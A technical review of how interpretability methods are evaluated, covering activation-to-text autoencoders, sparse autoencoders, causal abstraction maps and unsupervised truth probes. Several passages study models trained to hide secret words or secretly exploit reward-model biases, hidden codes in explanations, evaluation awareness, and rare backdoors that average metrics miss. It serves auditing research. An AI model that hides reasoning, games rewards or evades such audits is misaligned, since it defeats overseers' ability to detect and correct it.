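The verbaliser did well only when a stereotype based on the name gave the right answer. For the invented people, all methods scored zero on all six attributes, even though the target had learned the facts.

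Li and colleagues then reversed the set-up. The verbaliser had learned about the invented people and the target had not, so a faithful description of the target's activations would have scored zero. The trained verbaliser still gave the "right" answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute, by reporting facts that the target had not learned.

Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled version of this test for their activation oracles. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training data, and on Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%. These scores are low, but the facts may not have been firmly represented in the open target models' activations. Those models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

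The other tests used models trained to keep a secret. Each of 20 models gave hints about a word, such as "moon", without stating it, and the oracle had to name the word from activations on prompts that didn't contain it. It succeeded 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracle had trained only on the original model, so it couldn't have memorised each copy's word.

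*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a cleaner control with the same kind of model. Three models hiding different words processed exactly the same text, and the verbaliser gave three different answers. A tool that only restated the text or relied only on its own knowledge would have given the same answer each time. So activation-to-text tools can convey something about the target model, but not reliably.

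The developers' most practical test is harder to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had secretly learned to exploit the biases of reward models, the graders used in training. Its training data included documents about a made-up Oxford study of those biases. Agents with the natural language autoencoder identified the cause of its behaviour without access to the training data, and the autoencoder's explanations sometimes named the study. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model and had absorbed the same documents, so its explanations may have come partly from its own memory of them rather than from the activations. This would matter to an auditor who wants to know what the audited model was representing at a particular moment, though it hardly matters to one who wants to know what the model learned.

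### Private codes

The reconstruction error does not measure whether z is readable. In early experiments without the practice stage on summaries, some runs ended in garbled text while the variance explained kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added that stage, along with a penalty for drifting from the summaries' style.

The developers then checked whether readable explanations contained a hidden code. Paraphrasing an explanation, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French should destroy most codes but preserve the meaning. These changes reduced the variance explained only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or compressing the text to two or three sentences reduced it much more, but those edits also remove information. They still expect that enough training would produce a code.

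Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and also found little sign of one. When an outside model rewrote an explanation, the reconstruction typically moved by 2.1% of the distance to an explanation of a different activation. Shuffling the words moved it by 15%, so word order carries some information, as in ordinary English. However, 5% of the rewrites moved the reconstruction by more than 25%, and Denamganaï found no way to identify these rewrites from their text.

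### Empty truths and fluent falsehoods

If a score rewards any true description, "the model is processing text" gets the top score for every activation. Denamganaï formalises this by defining the informativeness of a claim as −log μ, where μ is the share of activations for which the claim is true. A claim that is always true, the counterpart of labelling a neuron "any text", has μ = 1 and an informativeness of 0, while a claim that is true of one activation in 1,024 has an informativeness of 10 bits.

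*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that activation oracles often give answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently false ones when pressed for details. Bauer and colleagues suspect that the earlier training questions encouraged this, because the activations often didn't contain the answers. Their changes raised the benchmark's score for specific answers from 0.076 to 0.205.

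They also found that an almost constant output can make an oracle look worse than it is. The original oracle tended to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions, so its accuracy at detecting whether a model was flattering the user was only 0.50. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, and its AUC was 0.83. AUC is a poor choice for rare features but works well here, because an accuracy of 0.50 for a near-constant answer suggests that "Yes" and "No" were correct about equally often.

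Rewarding truth directly can make descriptions vaguer. When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, their autoencoder made fewer false claims, apparently because its descriptions became vaguer. For an announcement about a Korean language programme, the standard version named universities and a student club, getting some of the names wrong. The version trained with the penalty began its description with "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". They now apply the penalty only in the last 50 of 550 training steps. This substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text, and vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on their scale.

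Scoring descriptions by reconstruction discourages those that are true but empty, because a description that fits every activation can't help to rebuild a particular one. The score is much less sensitive to false details. Denamganaï compared each explanation with explanations of other conversations, and the correct one gave a closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. He then had a language model change a single claim, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The original gave a closer reconstruction than these altered versions only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), where chance is 50%.

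This happens because the reconstructor is imprecise. Its output is about 22 degrees from the real activation, and changing one token moves the output by only 1.6 degrees. A false claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the score penalised harmless rewording about thirty times as much as a falsehood.

The experiment covers only one autoencoder, and it treats the original explanations as true. Some claims in those explanations were probably already false, which would pull the result towards 50%. Still, Šekrst and Geld reach the same conclusion by argument. They reason that a successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but a text can do this while describing the activation wrongly.

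The developers' own figures support this. Their explanations made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several points in a text.

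Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on every evaluation improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, the reconstruction reward kept rising, but the descriptions became less useful for dating books and for revealing how the model solved mathematics problems. They suggest that the verbaliser replaced information useful to an auditor with information more useful to the reconstructor.

Auditors can at least check claims about the input against the text, but they are more interested in claims about what the model believes, such as whether it suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled explanations at 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them expressed this suspicion. The share of transcripts counted was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which Claude Opus 4.6 never voiced the suspicion. It was 4% in ordinary coding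 sessions. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged. It rose when the researchers added to the model's activations a vector associated with being tested.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but object that it could represent artificial wording or benchmark formatting rather than a belief that the model is being tested. The realism edits don't show which reading is right, because they make a prompt look less artificial and also give the model less reason to suspect a test.

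## Sparse features and causal maps that fit any network

A tool has to find a feature before anyone can label it. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and only a few features are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover these directions.

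### The loss and its empty minima

An encoder turns an activation x into a code z, a long list of non-negative numbers that should mostly be zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b.

Each d is a dictionary entry, a direction meant to stand for one feature, and b is a constant. The standard training loss is the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m).

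The squared distance is the reconstruction error, and the sum multiplied by λ is the sparsity penalty. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the reconstruction term keeps the encoder from producing sparse labels that don't preserve the activation.

The penalty alone is lowest when every code is zero, so that the decoder outputs b for every activation. If the dictionary entries have length 1, all-zero codes also minimise the full loss when λ is at least twice the largest distance between an activation and b. When λ = 0, a dictionary can copy the input. With two entries per neuron, one for positive values and one for negative, it reproduces every activation exactly but adds no information beyond the original neurons.

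If the length of the entries were not fixed at 1, an autoencoder could make its codes 1,000 times smaller and its entries 1,000 times longer. The reconstruction would stay the same, but the penalty would almost vanish.

Another kind of copying does well on both terms, using a dictionary with one entry for each activation in the training data, pointing from b straight at it. Every code then needs only one non-zero number, and no other dictionary can get a lower loss at any λ, because entries of length 1 add up to the longest vector when they all point the same way. Real dictionaries are too small to list all the data like this. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries on 500 million tokens.

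### How absorption lowers the loss

A small dictionary with a sensible λ can still get a lower loss by misrepresenting the features. Suppose a network has two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, one for "animal" and one for "dog". A text about cats activates "animal", and a text about dogs activates both.

| Dictionary entries | Code for cat text | Code for dog text | Penalty for cat text | Penalty for dog text |
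|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animal" and "dog" | animal 1 | animal 1, dog 1 | λ | 2λ |
| "animal" and "animal + dog" | animal 1 | animal + dog 1.41 | λ | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly, so the second has the lower loss for any positive λ. This is still true if we count active entries instead of adding up their values, as some newer designs do. But the second dictionary's "animal" entry no longer responds to dogs.

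Researchers call this *feature absorption*. If "animal" never occurred without "dog", merging them into one entry would save the same amount. An auditor who watched an entry for "deception" could miss a common kind of deception because that kind had its own entry.

### Good reconstruction without the true features

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good reconstruction means an autoencoder has found the right features. They built artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four autoencoder designs, each with the correct dictionary size and target number of active entries.

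When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of them had entries with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest codes for each activation, found 99.9% of the features. The features were therefore recoverable, but the reconstruction score didn't show that three designs had missed nearly all of them.

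In a more realistic version, some features were much rarer than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features while the others found 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. This is unsurprising, because missing a rare feature barely increases reconstruction error. The most common features were active about 20,000 times as often as the rarest, and the most frequent 9% accounted for roughly 59% of all feature activity.

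The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in a real network. But on a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions, and the other designs were much further away despite explaining most of the variance.

### Interpretable features in an untrained network

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so developers often rely on how well another model can describe the features an autoencoder finds. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested that score on networks that had learned nothing. They trained autoencoders on five versions of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

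- the trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but keeping the original embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector each time a token appears

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated that feature.

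On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions did relatively worse on the smallest models. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much data gave similar results.

The descriptions of the random networks may have been accurate. A random network still gives each token its own consistent vector, so an entry can respond to a single word, such as "papers", and a description that names the word is correct. The control removes these consistent vectors, which explains its low score. But if we want to know what a model learned in training, a feature for the word "papers" is close to a null output, since we could have listed the vocabulary without the model.

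Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. For the largest model, only the trained version had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, a difference that the average score does not show.

Heap and colleagues don't conclude that autoencoders fail on trained models. They allow that an autoencoder may be interpreting even a random network correctly, because such a network does perform a simple computation when it passes on the sparse structure of its input. Multiplying a sparse combination of directions by a random matrix gives a sparse combination of new directions. They also point to earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained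 networks than from random ones. Useful chess concepts needn't be rare as words are, so the input has less sparse structure for a random network to pass on.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. One baseline has random dictionary directions that never change, so training can only adjust when each entry is active. Another has a random encoder, so training adjusts the directions and the activation thresholds. In a third, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

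They scored the dictionaries on reconstruction and two tasks, probing and editing. *Probing* picks the single entry that best separates texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and uses it as a classifier. *Editing* swaps codes to change one fact while keeping others, for example so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

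These are the results for one design of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of the entries were also about equally accurate for the fully trained dictionary (0.90) and the one whose directions were close to their random starting values (0.88).

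Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines "match" trained autoencoders, which is too strong. The headline comparisons, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, use a different baseline for each task, and no single baseline matches the trained autoencoders throughout. Across three settings and two designs, the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

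The best-performing baseline is also the least random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point, whereas the best of 73,728 random directions in this model would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with a given feature. This dictionary could therefore have learned a good deal during training.

The editing score also has an empty solution. An edit that changes nothing scores 0 for the intended fact and 1 for the others, averaging 0.5. In the two other settings, a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama-3-8B, even the trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One dictionary with random directions explained none of the variance on Llama and was at chance on probing, presumably because its codes were all zero. It still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained dictionary. Editing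 results from these two settings are therefore weak evidence of a dictionary's quality.

Two later studies found clearer advantages for trained dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used codes to match terms in areas such as formal mathematics and knowledge graphs. It compared a trained encoder with a random one of the same width and sparsity, with the criterion for success set in advance. The trained encoder was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. On formal mathematics it led by 0.10 to 0.55 in mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right match always comes first. The random encoder's codes did worse than the model's ordinary activations on every task.

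*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested whether adding a dictionary direction to a model's activations changes its output as intended. All 15 dictionaries beat random directions of the same strength, which achieved 13.4% of the intended effect. But only two beat a much simpler method, the difference between the average activations of two groups. Changing only the random seed moved the result by up to 18.4 percentage points, and reconstruction quality didn't predict which dictionaries would work.

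Trained dictionaries contain information that random ones lack, but a developer can't choose a good one by its reconstruction score. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. They recommend training the random baselines alongside any new design, repeating the runs with several seeds, and examining the gap between the design and the baselines separately for each metric.

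### Matching a network to an algorithm

Knowing a network's features doesn't tell us how it uses them. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out a theory for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. If it does, changing a step of the algorithm should have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Take a network that receives four objects and answers whether "a equals b" and "c equals d" are both true or both false. One candidate algorithm works out the left equality, then the right one, and compares them. The test goes as follows:

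1. Run the network on a base input where a equals b but c differs from d. The answer is "no".
2. Run it on a source input where a differs from b.
3. Copy the part of the source run's internal state that supposedly holds the left equality into the base run.
4. Check the new answer. In the algorithm, both equalities are now false, so the network should answer "yes".

The share of swaps that give the predicted answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

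The left equality may be spread over many neurons, so researchers use a map φ, a reversible function that rewrites the network's state as new variables and assigns some of them to each step of the algorithm. They swap those variables and use φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into a network state. Training adjusts φ so that the swaps give the predicted answers, which makes accuracy the auxiliary objective and the map the output.

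Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function applied layer by layer, a perfect map exists between almost any network and any algorithm for its task. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are
- different inputs always produce different internal states, in every layer
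- every answer is reachable from some state of each layer
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer
- the network solves the task

The proof works by turning the map into a lookup table. Because every input has its own internal state, φ can store a number identifying that input in every variable. After a swap, some variables might hold 17 and others 42. No ordinary input produces this mixture, so φ⁻¹ can send it to an unused state from which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts for that mixture. There are enough unused states because the inputs are countable and the states are not. The map then carries out all of the algorithm's computation, much as a selector can classify a review itself and pass on the answer in coded form.

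The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. On the equality task, linear maps did much worse in the third layer of a trained network than in earlier layers, which would suggest that the equalities are easier to find in the earlier layers. With flexible maps, which were reversible neural networks, this pattern disappeared and accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. On an untrained network, the most flexible map still achieved over 80% accuracy.

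They then tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Flexible maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size tested. The maps could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

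Flexible maps didn't always succeed. For an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in one step, accuracy stayed near 50% on the equality task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small. With only 1,000 training examples, it reached over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it didn't exceed 55%.

### What could justify a restricted map

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps. A linear map can rotate the space of activations but can't assign an arbitrary output to each mixture, so the proof no longer applies. On the largest language model in the experiment, linear maps became more accurate during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer flexible map was nearly perfect from the start.

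This looks like evidence for linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't formally justify that intuition. Linear maps were also sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

One justification for using only linear maps is empirical. If networks store the relevant variables as directions, a linear map is enough to find them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do contain such variables. However, researchers have mostly looked with linear maps, which weakens this evidence.

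The same paper argues that the choice of maps should also depend on the purpose of the explanation. For example, someone who plans to monitor a model with a linear probe needs to know only what such a probe can read, so a linear map is the right restriction even if the network also stores information in other ways. That restriction wouldn't be enough to show that a model has no hidden goal, because the test could miss a goal that is represented non-linearly.

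Another safeguard is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map's accuracy was low, as we would expect if it were close to a lookup table. It had earlier succeeded on held-out sentences, but these could contain names from training. A test set therefore has to differ from the training set in whatever the map might have memorised.

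### Percentage of loss explained

Researchers also score explanations by how much of a model's performance they preserve. They replace part of the model with what the explanation predicts for it, such as a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and measure the loss, which is low when the model predicts text well. The score is

(L_removed − L_explanation) / (L_removed − L_model).

L_removed is the loss with that part of the model removed, usually by setting its activations to zero. L_model is the loss of the intact model. Removing the part without replacing it scores 0%, so an empty explanation gets no credit. But an exact copy of the part scores 100% and explains nothing, so the explanation also has to be understandable to a person.

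The percentage depends heavily on how much the removal raises the loss. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2 and the explanation gives 2.3. If removal raises the loss to 5, the score is 90%. If it raises the loss to 12, the same explanation scores 97%.

A more serious objection is that the score is an average, while the behaviour that matters for safety may be rare. Suppose a model acts as a helpful assistant on all but one in a million inputs, and on that one it takes an opportunity to cause serious harm. The explanation "this model is a helpful assistant" gives the same loss as the model on ordinary inputs and a loss 10 higher on the rare one, so the average loss rises from 2 to 2.00001. If removal gives a loss of 5, the explanation scores 99.9997%. A test on 100,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of missing the rare case, in which case the score is exactly 100%.

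Defenders of the score reply that explaining most of a language model's loss in terms people understand would still be impressive. If a model were secretly planning against its developers, it would probably reason about this on many inputs, so a full explanation of 99.9% of the loss might have to include that reasoning. This argument is plausible for plans the model often thinks about, but much weaker for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into the model to stay inactive until a specific trigger appears.

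The reply also fails for tasks that people already know how to solve. Anyone can write a program that adds numbers, and it will predict the answers of a network that adds correctly. The program will explain almost all the loss, but it is a null output. To learn whether the network works the same way, we have to test its internal steps. *Causal scrubbing* does this by replacing activations with ones from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, and checking whether the loss hardly changes.

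The percentage is still useful for tracking progress, since an explanation that recovers 60% of the loss is missing something. It is also more reassuring if developers run the explanation instead of the model, because behaviour the explanation omits then can't occur. Otherwise, they can compare the two on each input as it arrives and flag large differences. In the example, the two differ by 10 on the dangerous input, although the average differs by only 0.00001.

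## Finding what a model believes without labelled answers

An auditor may want to know whether a model represents a particular statement as true. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property from the model's activations, can detect this if someone has labelled enough statements to train it. But nobody can label questions that are too hard for people, and a probe trained on people's mistakes may learn what people believe instead of what the model represents. Several methods therefore use no labels and search for sets of answers with a property that true answers must have, such as not contradicting one another. However, many useless sets of answers also have this property.

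### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced the best-known of these methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS writes each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one text in this *contrast pair* is true. A linear probe turns the language model's activation for each text into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".

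Training minimises the average over all questions of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The left-hand term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand term, the confidence loss, is zero when at least one of them is 0. After training, the probe outputs "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
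|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 on everything | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 on everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 on everything | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| "Yes" version always true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right on every question | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe that outputs 0 for every input would score perfectly on the confidence loss alone, and one that outputs 0.5 for every input would score perfectly on the consistency loss alone. Adding the two losses rules out both, and even the best constant output, 0.4, gives a total loss well above zero. But a probe whose output depends only on the last word still gets the same loss as a correct one.

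Burns and colleagues remove that solution by normalising the activations before training. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". The probe's weighted sums then have the same average in both groups, so they can't always be higher for "Yes".

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate. Asking the models directly, with their answers adjusted to be half "yes" and half "no", gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on true labels reached 83.7%. CCS also stayed accurate when the prompt contained wrong answers for the model to imitate. For one model, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

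These are good results for a method without labels, but no probe could score below 50%. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe using whichever reading was more accurate.

### Every yes-or-no feature gets a perfect loss

The hope behind CCS was that few features other than truth would satisfy both conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies them.

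Let h be any rule that gives each question a 1 or a 0, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Take the probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its losses on any question are

- consistency: (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0
- confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

The total loss is zero, the lowest possible, and the probe's answer to each question is h. With 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such rules, and they all have the same loss as the true answers.

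A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any chosen set of answers, another probe gives those answers with the same loss, provided the confidence loss treats probabilities near 1 like those near 0. This second probe replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the first disagrees with the chosen answers. So a probe for any other feature could have the same loss as a truthful probe.

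The theorems show that such probes exist but, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, not that training finds them. A linear probe may be unable to express most of these rules. On small datasets this limits the probe less than it seems to, because a linear probe can usually fit any mixture of answers if the activations have more than twice as many dimensions as there are training pairs. But a probe that had fitted noise would fail on new questions. Features that the model itself represents are more serious alternatives to truth, because they would carry over to new questions just as truth does.

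### Planting a distraction

Farquhar and colleagues planted features of this kind to find out what training does in practice. In their first experiment, the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Each prompt ended with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. They tested three language models (T5-11B, a version of it trained to follow instructions, and Chinchilla-70B) and trained each probe from 50 random starting points.

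On Chinchilla, CCS and two simpler methods did well with ordinary prompts. When the random words were added, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. The simpler methods, which look for the direction of greatest variation or for two clusters, sorted the prompts by "Banana" and "Shed" instead. Many of the CCS probes did the same with 100% accuracy, but others that differed only in their starting points did not. The instruction-tuned model was less affected by the random words.

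CCS can pick up a word that appears in both versions of a pair. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, attribute this to how the word interacts with the answer word. Suppose that, along one direction, the "positive" and "negative" versions lie at 1.5 and −1.5 in "Banana" prompts but at 0.5 and −0.5 in "Shed" prompts. Subtracting the average for each version, 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", leaves 0.5 and −0.5 for "Banana", and −0.5 and 0.5 for "Shed". A probe along this direction is perfectly consistent, and it answers "positive" exactly when the prompt contains "Banana".

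A second experiment used a more realistic distraction. Each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, whose view of the review was randomly positive or negative. The probes on Chinchilla predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In the instruction-tuned model, the effect was clear only when the opinion was repeated several times. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes may not represent Alice's opinion, because checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt would give the same result.

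In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but it didn't include her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave the wrong answers she would give about companies, while doing well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly stayed accurate. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result on three other models and generally found weaker distraction than Farquhar and colleagues had.

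### Repairs to the probe

Laurito and colleagues address this by normalising similar prompts separately. They average the two activations in each pair, which should cancel out the truth but keep the distraction, and group the pairs by these averages. Subtracting the averages within each group turns all the numbers in the "Banana" example into zero. On Mistral-7B with random words, this raised CCS's accuracy from 0.53 to 0.77, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained with labels. With Alice's opinion, accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.77.

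Grouping did not make the answers less dependent on how the prompt is phrased. CCS was 66% accurate on a set of common claims with a plain prompt, and 76% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. Grouping changed neither figure by more than one percentage point. Laurito and colleagues say their method can't separate what a model knows from what it represents a character as knowing.

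Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, examined what each part of the loss contributes. If the confidence loss only prevents the answer 0.5, any other way of preventing it should work equally well. They dropped the confidence loss and blocked that answer in two other ways. Accuracy on five datasets fell from 87–100% to 58–74%. Dropping the consistency loss reduced accuracy much less, to 81–100%.

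The confidence loss evidently pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. This helps when truth is the most prominent difference within the pairs, but misleads the probe when another difference is more prominent. The effect also fits an observation by Farquhar and colleagues that CCS mostly agrees with the method that finds the direction of greatest variation without using consistency.

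Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to how much the activations vary in each direction. This turns the search into a standard matrix problem with an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on the starting point. The method was about as accurate as CCS. The solution also shows whether a dataset isolates a single feature that differs within the pairs, but not whether that feature is truth.

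### Labels that predict one another

A later method asks more of the answers than consistency. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describe internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which labels a set of claims as true or false and then fine-tunes the model on its own labels. The score for a set of labels is

α × Σ log P(label | its claim and all the other labelled claims) − number of inconsistencies.

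The sum, called *mutual predictability*, is high if the model can infer each label from the others. Labels should be easy to infer if they all follow one concept the model knows, such as mathematical correctness.

Giving every claim the same label is also very predictable. Wen and colleagues identify this as an empty solution and add the logical constraints to exclude it. For mathematics problems and factual questions, the constraint is that two different answers to the same question can't both be true.

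This excludes "True" for everything but allows "False" for everything. Suppose we have 1,000 claims, in 500 pairs of conflicting answers. The model gives each label a probability of 0.99 when all the labels are the same and 0.9 when they are correct. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50, and their formula counts each conflict twice:

| Labels | α × predictability | Inconsistencies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
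| All "False" | −503 | 0 | −503 |
| All "True" | −503 | 1,000 | −1,503 |
| Correct | −5,268 | 0 | −5,268 |

The probabilities are made up, but they show that all "False" can score highest without incurring a penalty. Even all "True" scores higher than the correct labels here, because the penalty is small next to a weight of 50. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score left many inconsistencies, so the algorithm also repairs conflicts directly. It tries every permitted combination of labels for the two claims and keeps the one with the best score. Labelling both "False" is permitted, so this step doesn't exclude the empty solution either.

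The search seems to prevent the algorithm from giving every claim the same label. It starts with eight randomly labelled claims, which include both labels 127 times out of 128. It then adds or revises one label at a time, choosing the label to which the model assigns a higher probability given the others. As long as the existing labels are mixed and follow some rule, the model will tend to apply that rule. To reach all "False", the search would have to pass through many sets of labels that are neither uniform nor consistent with the rule. When Wen and colleagues removed the constraints for the factual questions, the results were only moderately worse, because the search rarely ended with a single label.

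In the third task, judging which of two chatbot responses is better, the search almost always ended with the same label on every example unless the constraint was applied. The stated constraint is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true, which again permits two "False" labels. But a worked example in the appendix requires the two labels to differ. That version rules out giving every example the same label, which would explain why the constraint matters so much for this task.

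The method works well on these tasks:

| Task | ICM | CCS | Training on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Factual questions with common misconceptions | 90.9% | 63.0% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the better response | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) |

Wen and colleagues also used a variant of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched a version trained with production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

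They then built a task on which the method had to fail. In each pair of poems, one mentioned the sun, and that poem always counted as correct. The model could not have known about this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. Such a failure might not show in the score, because labels based on an ordinary idea of good poetry could predict one another very well. A high score suggests that the labels follow some concept the model knows, but someone has to check that it is the intended one.

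### A student that trusts its own answers

Another approach starts from labels that are partly wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained strong models from the GPT-4 family on labels produced by much weaker models, to simulate people supervising a model more capable than they are. Automated researchers have since worked on the same problem. The usual measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR). If the weak model is 60% accurate, and the strong model reaches 75% with weak labels and would reach 90% with true labels, the PGR is 0.5.

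A student that imitates its supervisor too closely will also copy the supervisor's mistakes. The *auxiliary confidence loss* therefore rewards the student for trusting itself:

(1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1).

CE is cross-entropy, which is zero when the student gives the target a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls. The weight α rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, reaching a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

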